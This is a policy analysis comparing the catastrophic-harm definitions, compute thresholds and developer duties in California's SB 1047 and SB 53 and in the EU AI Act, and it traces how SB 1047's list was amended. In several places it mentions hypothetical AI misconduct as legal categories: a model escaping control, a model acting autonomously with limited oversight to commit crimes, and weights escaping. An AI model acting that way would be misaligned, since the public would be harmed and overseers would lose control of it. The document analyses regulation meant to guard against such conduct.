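# Lists of Catastrophic Harms in California's and the European Union's Frontier AI Laws

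## How a training-compute threshold and a list of harms work together in one law

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California and the European Union have produced three such texts since 2024. Senate Bill 1047 passed the California legislature, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower bill, Senate Bill 53, later became law. The EU put its rules on "systemic risk" into the AI Act and added a Code of Practice that companies may sign.

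All three use the amount of computation that went into training a model to determine which developers the law covers. They also describe the harms those developers must guard against, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid.

- 12 July 2024: The EU published the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August. The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models; the Council and the Parliament added one, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts.
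- 28 and 29 August 2024: The two houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, and it never took effect.
- 9 July 2025: The author of both California bills announced in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rebuilding SB 53 around the advice of an expert group Newsom had convened.
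- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply. The Code of Practice had come out the month before.
- 29 September 2025: SB 53 became law, with effect from January 2026.
- 2 August 2026: The EU's rules on these models became enforceable, the occasion for Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

California is still adding to SB 53. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Governor Newsom told state agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations on measures including mandatory independent verification and kill switches. His office released the next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*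 (2026) covers them alongside California's.

### Training compute, and one estimate worked through

To train a model, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and usually written as a power of ten. People often confuse this total with a speed. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, mistakenly gives SB 1047's figure as operations "per second".

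For many large language models a rule of thumb gets close enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put it this way:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six has a simple origin. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about four more. Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

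6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. A company that had trained nothing bigger and offered the model in both places would have systemic-risk duties in the EU and none under SB 53. The company would have to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to pass California's threshold.

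The European Commission also accepts an estimate of training compute based on the hardware, found by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Its worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, of which the chip reaches 50%. At that rate, the model above takes about 21 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for eight weeks, so nobody would train it by accident.

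A model's parameter count alone is a bad guide to its training compute. One model in the annex to the guidelines has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations, because its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens.

Deciding what else to count is more a legal question than a technical one. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and keeps the best ten for training, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the texts are publicly accessible. Compute used for safety testing or failed experiments does not count. Neither does the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a large model teaches a smaller one. A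 capable small model can therefore fall well below the threshold while its parent is far above it. Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, which would not change how either law treats the model discussed earlier.

SB 53 has much less detail on what compute counts toward the threshold. The statute (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws) counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. It has no rule on synthetic data or distillation, so a developer near 10^26 must decide for itself whether to count them.

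### The thresholds side by side

| Text | Compute threshold | Money | Who can change it, or reach past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations; or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Training cost above $100 million; fine-tuning cost above $10 million | A state agency, by yearly regulation, the first due by January 2027 |
| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | None for basic duties; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
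| EU AI Act (in force) | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | None | The Commission, by amending the threshold or by designating single models under Annex XIII |

The money column hides a change of mind in California. In SB 1047 the dollar figure belonged to the model: a training run had to pass both 10^26 operations and $100 million at average cloud prices. That meant the bill's reach would have shrunk as computing got cheaper. On the European Commission's H100 figures, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, so once the going rate fell below roughly $1.80 an hour, a run just over the compute line would have dropped out of the bill altogether. (SB 1047 also put duties on the operators of large computing clusters, with a threshold that really was a speed, 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that speed gets to 10^26 in under twelve days.)

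SB 53 applies its dollar threshold to the company's revenue. Anyone who trains or starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue with its affiliates passed $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a full safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of its risk assessments. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that late amendments raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opposition concerns. Revenue helps show which companies can afford to comply, but it has no evident link to danger. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the additional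 requirements for large developers.

The EU has no money test, but it has a way out and a second way in. Above 10^25, the law presumes that a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the line, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the European Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk. Below 10^25, the Commission can still designate a model. Annex XIII of the Act has the criteria for that, among them the size of the model and its data, benchmark results, and reach, for which 10,000 registered business users is one marker. California has no power like this over a single model. (A lower European figure, 10^23, marks roughly where a model starts to count as general-purpose at all,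 and brings documentation and copyright duties only.)

Each text treats companies that build on someone else's model differently. SB 1047 would have covered them if they fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, they become providers in their own right only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 sets no separate threshold for these companies, and its definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the company itself use more than 10^26 operations.

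### Who must act, and on what

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection split its discussion of SB 53's scope into two questions: which risks are especially concerning, and who has to comply. The law uses a description of harms to define the risks and a compute threshold to determine who must comply. A university that trained a model with 10^24 operations would not be a frontier developer, so it would not have to report to the state even if the model were good at designing nerve agents, which are on California's harm list. A company that trained a model with 10^27 operations would be covered, but SB 53 would not require it to assess the risk of the model libeling thousands of people, because libel is not on the list.

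Each law's description of harm helps define developers' duties. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to test whether its model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. If harm followed from a violation, the attorney general could have sued. SB 53 is less strict, and nothing in it forbids a release. It requires a large developer to publish how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk", and its duty to report incidents uses the same definition. EU providers must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. A single definition can therefore determine which risks a company must assess, what it must report to the government, and what it can be held liable for in court, so widening the definition widens every duty that refers to it.

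The compute threshold and the list of harms are less separate in the EU's law than in California's. The EU's Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the compute threshold is meant to detect them. A provider that shows its model poses no systemic risk is no longer covered by the regime at all, whereas a California developer above 10^26 operations stays covered however harmless its model is.

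### Three ways to describe harm

SB 53 has a closed list of harms. It covers CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. A developer therefore knows what it has to assess, but has no duty to assess a new kind of disaster until the legislature amends the law.

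SB 1047's list of named harms was followed by a residual clause covering other grave harms of comparable severity. A residual clause keeps a list from becoming outdated, but it makes the law somewhat less certain, since developers have to guess which unnamed harms a court would find comparable. The named harms still matter a good deal under such a clause because they set the standard of comparison.

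The EU started instead with an open definition, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*. It covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so long as they can spread at scale. Almost anything large could qualify, so the definition alone would let each company decide what to look for, and a company might look for very little. The Code of Practice therefore requires every signatory always to assess four specified systemic risks, as well as any others it identifies. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has the Act's duties, and must persuade the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

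### Severity, causation and exclusions

Naming a kind of harm is only part of defining it. Suppose a hypothetical law requires developers to guard against "a toxic release, materially enabled by a covered model, that kills more than 50 people, unless the model only repeated public information". A man sabotages a chemical plant by using a covered model to write software that holds a valve open. The leak kills 40 people, too few to meet the law's definition.

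This leak falls short of the severity threshold of 50. If it had killed 60 people, the next question would be whether the model "materially enabled" the release, since the man caused it and the model contributed software. The model's contribution looks material if he would have needed months to write the software himself, but if he would have needed only an afternoon, the developer could credibly argue that it wasn't. If the same program had been available on a public forum for years, the exclusion in the closing words would put the leak outside the law regardless of how many people died.

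The actual texts differ on each point. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined from a single incident, or a billion dollars of property damage. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" and gave no number. SB 1047 used the phrase "caused or materially enabled", while SB 53 uses "materially contribute", and a court might not treat these as the same test. Both bills exclude certain publicly accessible information. The EU definition has no casualty figure and no such exclusion.

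SB 53 also applies its severity threshold to a risk, so an accident below the threshold does not establish how large the risk is. A leak that killed 40 people could be good evidence that the model involved might help someone kill 60, and a developer that knew about the leak would find it hard to call the larger harm unforeseeable.

### Why a drafter would want both parts

Compute appeals to legislators mainly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Capabilities are much harder to know early. *Recital 111*, which gives the EU's reasons for the threshold, acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may only become clear once it is on the market.

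A compute threshold does not distinguish between models by the harm they could cause. A developer could spend 10^26 operations training a chatbot or a weather model, and SB 1047 would have covered both, since its definition included any AI model of sufficient size and cost. SB 53 and the AI Act apply their thresholds only to general-purpose models. Even among those, critics say compute is a poor proxy for danger, and the European Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

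If a law used SB 53's harm list without a threshold, on the other hand, every start-up and university laboratory would have to find out whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, which takes specialists most of them do not have. In its findings in AGORA, the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It accepted that the threshold would miss some dangerous models, acknowledging that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

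A compute threshold may become outdated within a few years as training methods improve, and the three texts differ in what they tie the threshold to. SB 1047 tied it to the harm list by requiring the yearly regulations to keep the threshold on models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. If more efficient methods had let models gain weapons-relevant skill with only 10^25 operations of training, the agency would have had to consider lowering the threshold. The EU's threshold must reflect the state of the art, and Recital 111 adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gave the figure as 10^25.

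SB 53 broke the link between the compute threshold and the listed harms. Its yearly review is meant to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the compute used at the frontier rises even when the compute needed for a given harm falls. The review must also weigh whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all favour a simple number like compute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised in its analysis that the compute needed for a catastrophically dangerous model may fall, and it interpreted the review as leaving room for criteria based on capability. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

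## SB 1047: how California first defined critical harm

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The bill went through twelve versions before it reached Governor Newsom in September, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the date of each. An Assembly committee rewrote the harm list in June, and legislators amended it again over the summer.

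| | Introduced, February | Committee rewrite, June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Link to the model | Someone could use the model to enable the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it | The model caused or enabled the harm | The model caused or "materially enabled" the harm |
| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | Unchanged | Unchanged |
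| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Same severity, but the model must carry out the attack or give precise instructions |
| The model's own conduct | $500 million of damage; autonomous; any breach of the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage; autonomous; a serious or violent felony | Same severity; limited human oversight; a Penal Code crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
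| Residual clause | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Unchanged |
| Exclusions | None | Publicly accessible information | Three |

### The spring text: what a model could do

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) based its duties on "hazardous capability". A covered model (roughly, one above the compute threshold) had such a capability if someone could use it to enable a listed harm that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The bill used "critical harm" only as a label for the listed harms.

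A capability is a property of the model, so a developer can test for it before anyone gets hurt. The bill made this test demanding by counting capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out. A developer could not have relied on training its model to refuse questions about nerve agents if experts could remove the refusals through further training.

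Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer could also make the determination if the model would score below another model that plainly lacked such capabilities. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer had to secure the model, build in a shutdown mechanism and write a safety protocol, and it could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. Because the list ended with a residual clause, a developer seeking the determination would also have had to rule out unnamed threats before the model existed.

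The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, kept the harm list word for word but made the safety determination optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. By early June legislators had narrowed two items on the list. A model's autonomous conduct counted only if it caused bodily harm, theft or damage to property, and the residual clause covered only "grave" threats.

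### The June rewrite

The next changes came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee objected that the bill alternated between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" and defined one merely by reference to the other. Its amendments dropped "hazardous capability" and made the duties depend on the risk that a model would cause or enable a critical harm.

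Replacing the capability test with a risk test, which took safeguards into account, made the bill easier to satisfy for developers with strong safeguards. Under the capability test, a developer with a dangerous model could not claim the exemption, however good its safeguards were. The committee also dropped the ban on starting to train a risky model.

But the committee also abolished the limited duty exemption, so every developer above the threshold would have had to write a protocol and assess its model. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had complained that the exemption was a catch-22, because developers had to judge a model before training it but could not do so without training it. The committee also found the exemption confusing, but the Chamber is unlikely to have wanted it abolished.

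The spring text of SB 1047 counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee pointed out that the bill might therefore not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, since the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The stabbings might not have qualified anyway, because the item on autonomous conduct counted dollars of damage, not casualties. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore removed the "significantly more difficult" test, which had applied to every item, and added an exclusion for harms arising from publicly accessible information. This change considerably widened the definition for harms a model does itself.

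The committee warned that its own wording of the exclusion would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what their users post. The exclusion also made no allowance for online information that had originally come from another advanced model. Wiener promised to keep working on the exclusion.

In June, the committee also added mass casualties to the items on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct. Before that, an attack on hospital computers that killed hundreds of people but did $50 million of damage would have counted only under the residual clause. The committee also narrowed the item on autonomous conduct by requiring the conduct to amount to a "serious or violent felony". California's Penal Code lists the felonies in those two classes, such as murder, robbery and arson. The lists do not include fraud or ordinary theft, so this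 item would no longer have covered a model that stole a billion dollars by fraud.

Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript from CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom.

### The final list, item by item

The final text is the enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed at the end of August. It lists four kinds of critical harm.

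**CBRN weapons.** This item covers creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. It was in the bill as introduced and never changed. Unlike the next two items, it has no dollar threshold, so a radiological device that made a city centre unusable without killing or injuring many people would have counted as a critical harm only under the residual clause.

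**Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure** count only if they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. In the June version, the model needed only to enable the attack, which might have included explaining how a type of industrial controller works or polishing the English of a phishing email. Legislators later excluded that sort of help by requiring the model to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. The final wording doesn't define "precise", so it's unclear whether a model that found a flaw in a utility's software without writing the attack would have met the definition. The damage from a series of attacks counts together, so twenty attacks costing $30 million each would have passed the threshold.

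The definition of critical infrastructure stayed the same throughout. It covered any physical or virtual asset, system or network whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on physical or economic security, public health or safety in California, and it did not list sectors. The power grid and the water supply clearly meet this test, and a large payment network probably does. The effect had to occur in the state, but the asset could be anywhere. An attack on an ordinary retailer would not have come under this item, however much it cost.

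**The model's own conduct.** The severity threshold is again mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The model must act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. The conduct must also be something that, if a human did it, would be a Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

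This definition is mostly broader than the June version. "Limited" oversight can include an AI agent whose user checks on it every few hours, which "autonomously" arguably did not. Fraud and theft were covered again because the crime no longer had to be a serious or violent felony. Legislators also added soliciting a crime and aiding and abetting one, so a model that persuaded people to commit a crime, or helped them do it, could meet the definition without committing the crime itself. The definition is narrower in that it excludes offences that require only ordinary negligence or no fault at all, as well as crimes in other California codes, such as most drug offences.

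The item is awkward because nobody knows how to establish that a model acted with intent. The June version dealt with this by covering conduct that would be a felony if a human engaged in it "with the requisite mental state". The final text omitted that phrase, so a defence lawyer could have argued that the state had to prove something like intent in the model. A court would more likely have imagined a human doing the same thing on purpose, because the item would almost never apply if the state had to prove a model's intent.

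**Other grave harms.** The residual clause covers other grave harms to public safety and security that are comparable in severity to the named ones. In June, the committee had changed "threats" to "harms", which narrowed the clause modestly because a threat can exist without any harm occurring.

### Half a billion dollars and an unknown number of people

The $500 million figure was also in the bill from the start, with no explanation of its source. The bill did not specify what kind of "damage" counted toward it, so the cost of a blackout might have included lost business as well as broken equipment. The figure would have risen with California's consumer price index from January 2026, reaching about $672 million after ten years at 3% inflation.

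The legislature wanted that adjustment rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Such precision about half a billion dollars is strange, since the alternative, "mass casualties", had no number. In ordinary usage casualties include the injured as well as the dead, but a court would have had to decide whether ten people were enough, or fifty.

The lack of a specific casualty threshold matters less before a release than after an attack. A developer testing whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent cannot predict whether an attack would kill eight people or eight thousand, and if the model can help, the sensible response is much the same either way. But after an attack with a dozen victims, whether a critical harm had occurred could have depended on where the threshold lay.

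### "Materially enabled" and the three exclusions

The last changes to the definition came in August, after what Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described as productive conversations with people from industry, universities and the open-source community. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he was not a neutral source, but his overview gives reasons for several changes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had also asked for amendments. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the new version was about halfway between its proposals and the earlier bill.

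The main change was from "enabled" to "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model until it is dangerous. If the bad actor could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and the original was no help, its developer has not materially enabled the harm. Calvin presented the change as a clarification, since ordinary tort law (the law on compensation for injuries) would give the same answer. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August bill, predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have managed the harm without it.

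This brought back a good part of the comparison that the committee had removed in June. It also has a well-known weakness when an attacker has access to two companies' models and either would be enough for the attack. The attack would still happen without one of them, so neither model is a but-for cause, and both developers could claim to be innocent. Courts have ways of dealing with this when two people each start a fire that would have burned down the house on its own, but the bill didn't mention the problem.

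Three exclusions followed the list.

The exclusion for public information covers harms from information in a model's output if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information from sources other than a covered model. The June version had referred only to information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", so the later wording narrowed the exclusion and widened the definition of critical harm. Calvin explained the "ordinary person" test with a bioweapon that someone makes and releases by following a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. That harm counts because an ordinary person could not put the papers together, even though each may be public. Harm from the bioweapon "cookbooks" mentioned in the *Section-By-Section Summary* does not count, because anyone can find them with a search engine.

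The wording about other sources addresses the committee's worry that developers might use one advanced model to excuse another. A developer could not have defended itself by showing that a competitor's covered model gives the same recipe. It is less clear whether the developer could have cited the competitor's answer once someone had posted it on a public forum, since a forum is not a covered model.

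The exclusion for combined software applies when someone combines a covered model with other software, including other models, and the covered model does not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. It would presumably cover harm from a hacking tool that used a covered model only to format its reports.

The remaining exclusion concerns the developer's role rather than the model's. It removes any harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Because storage is included, a developer whose model was stolen from badly guarded servers and used in an attack could not have relied solely on the defense that it had never released the model.

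### What a developer would have had to do about critical harm

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by hackers with the resources of a state. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which could happen if a hospital or power company depended on the model.

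The developer also had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for information such as trade secrets. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It also had to address later modifications, which partly retained the spring text's coverage of what experts could bring out by fine-tuning.

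The legal standard for most of this was "reasonable care". Earlier versions had required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Calvin attributed the change to the recognition that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison with competitors would have put some pressure on the least careful company, but it would have had little effect if all of them were careless.

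Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

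The bill prohibited developers from using or releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The spring text had directed developers to "refrain" from such a release. The committee looked the word up in Merriam-Webster, which gives the example of not following a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably did not ban anything. Its June amendment made the ban explicit for a model that "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and by August "can" had become "will". This change was probably necessary to keep the ban from depending on remote possibilities, since many useful models could contribute to a disaster under some conditions.

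Early versions of the bill called for outside auditors only "as appropriate". The committee made audits mandatory from 2028 and added a requirement that developers get a certificate from an accredited auditor before each release. The final bill moved the start of audits up to January 2026 but dropped the certificate. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted report.

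A developer also had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to believe reasonably that it had occurred. The final definition has two parts. The event must demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and it must do so in one of these ways:

- A covered model acts on its own, other than at a user's request.
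- Someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or the weights leak or escape.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
- Someone uses the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The February version did not require increased risk. It counted any theft of a covered model's weights as an incident, along with any "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by the model acting on its own. In April legislators limited the second category to behaviour that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. By June the whole definition depended on critical harm. Developers still had to report near misses, because no harm had to occur. But the word "demonstrably" left room for them not to report a theft whose consequences they could not yet judge, and many thefts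 would still be hard to judge after 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who warned the authorities about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even from a model too small for the law to cover. But it defined critical harm as harm that a *covered* model caused or materially enabled, so read literally, the bill implied that a smaller model could never pose such a risk. A judge would probably have disregarded this drafting mistake to give the protection some effect.

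### Penalties, and the weight of the residual clause

The attorney general could have sued over any violation, but the remedies depended on which duty the developer had violated. A breach of the whistleblower rules could have brought a civil penalty even if no one was harmed. Other violations could have brought one only if they caused death, bodily harm, or theft of or damage to property, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, which might have been far larger after a disaster.

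A violation that caused one death was enough for the penalty, even if no critical harm occurred. Many of the developer's duties, however, were defined by critical harm, such as the duty to take reasonable care against an attack on the water supply. If a failure to take that care led to a smaller attack that killed one person, the developer could have faced a penalty even though the attack fell far below the severity threshold.

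A court could also step in before any harm had occurred. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024): an order to fix a glaring vulnerability before the developer continues distributing the model. In the spring version, the conditions were roughly reversed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) says courts could issue orders and award damages only in response to harm or an imminent risk, with no such condition on the penalty. That penalty was also a percentage of the full cost of developing the model, excluding labour, rather than of the computing cost alone.

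The residual clause made it uncertain what counted as a critical harm. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to decide whether a harm the bill didn't name was grave enough to count, and a judge might have reviewed that decision years later, after the harm had happened and looked obvious. If the developer had guessed wrong, it might have broken the law by releasing the model, and it could have owed penalties and damages or had to withdraw a product. A cautious company would therefore have treated doubtful cases as if the clause covered them, perhaps delaying a useful model.

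The same residual clause would affect developers less in a disclosure law such as SB 53. A developer in doubt could add a chapter to its published framework or file a report that turned out to be unnecessary. It could still pay a penalty for leaving something out, but it would not have to keep the model off the market. Yet SB 53 has a closed list, even though it is milder than SB 1047, which had an open list and could have stopped a release.

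However, the clause covered only grave harms to public safety and security that were comparable to mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage. Courts also usually read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the named ones. A developer could also have argued that the clause should not cover what legislators had deliberately taken out, such as cyberattacks in which the model gave only general help.

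The change to reasonable care also made the clause on unnamed threats much less demanding, though its wording barely changed. In February, a developer that wanted the safety determination had to rule out the possibility of such threats, under penalty of perjury, before training the model. By August, it had to take only the precautions a reasonable person would take, which do not include guarding against disasters nobody could have foreseen.

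## The objections to SB 1047, the veto and the expert report that followed

In the summer of 2024, members of Congress, AI companies, investors, trade groups and academics sent letters about SB 1047 to Wiener, Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Many worried about compliance costs, open-source software or whether a state should regulate AI at all. Opponents also objected to which models the bill covered and which harms it named, and Newsom raised some of the same objections when he vetoed it.

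The bill also had supporters, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they and their colleagues described the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

### Extreme harms and everyday ones

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticised the bill's choice of harms in a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She thought the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She argued that there was ample evidence of harm from discrimination and misinformation, but little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. A week later,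 she and seven other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that they criticised the bill for concentrating on the most extreme harms imaginable and paying too little attention to deepfakes and disinformation.

Lofgren also pointed out that developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, so the bill would make companies liable on the basis of guidance that did not exist yet. Catastrophic harms are indeed harder to test for. An employer can check a hiring model for discrimination by comparing how it scores men and women, but nobody can let a novice make a nerve agent to find out whether a model helps. The evidence about catastrophic harms will therefore usually be indirect, and lawmakers who could act only on demonstrated harm would have to wait for the first disaster.

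Sunny Gandhi, vice president of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, answered the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. He conceded that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, but he saw no need to choose between present and future harms. About 30 other AI bills were still pending in California that August, including bills on election deepfakes and on discrimination by automated decision tools. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks.

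Legislators would have had to rewrite most of SB 1047 to cover deepfakes properly. People can make deepfakes with image models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and the harm to one victim would never reach the bill's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

NetChoice (2024), a trade association writing with seven other groups, went further than Lofgren and called the listed harms "entirely theoretical". The groups pointed out that nobody had yet misused a general-purpose model to cause a mass casualty event. They also cited research concluding that large language models pose no existential threat because they cannot acquire new skills independently. That research has little bearing on the bill, since a model can help someone build a weapon without learning new skills independently. Gandhi's evidence for the other side was also fairly modest. One of his examples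 was a study in which researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills. In 2024 both sides were mostly arguing about models that nobody had released yet.

After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thought the bill focused on speculative misuse. (Anna Eshoo was another California Democrat in the House.) For CBRN weapons, they proposed federal rules on the physical tools that people need to make them instead. This is a good argument about nerve agents, which nobody can make without the right chemicals, but it doesn't address a cyberattack on a power grid. OpenAI (2024) also wanted to leave CBRN risks to the federal government, but because it regarded them as a national security matter for agencies with the right expertise. It suggested that states deal with deepfakes and bias in hiring instead. It did not dispute the bill's definitions of harm.

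### Vague words in the list

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee to remove the residual clause, calling it a "vague catch-all". The company did not elaborate, but a developer can't hire experts to test for unspecified "other grave harms" the way it can hire chemists to test whether a model can explain how to make sarin.

The undefined phrase "mass casualties" drew little criticism. Anthropic's proposal kept it, defining a catastrophe as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. NetChoice quoted the phrase but objected only that the harm was theoretical.

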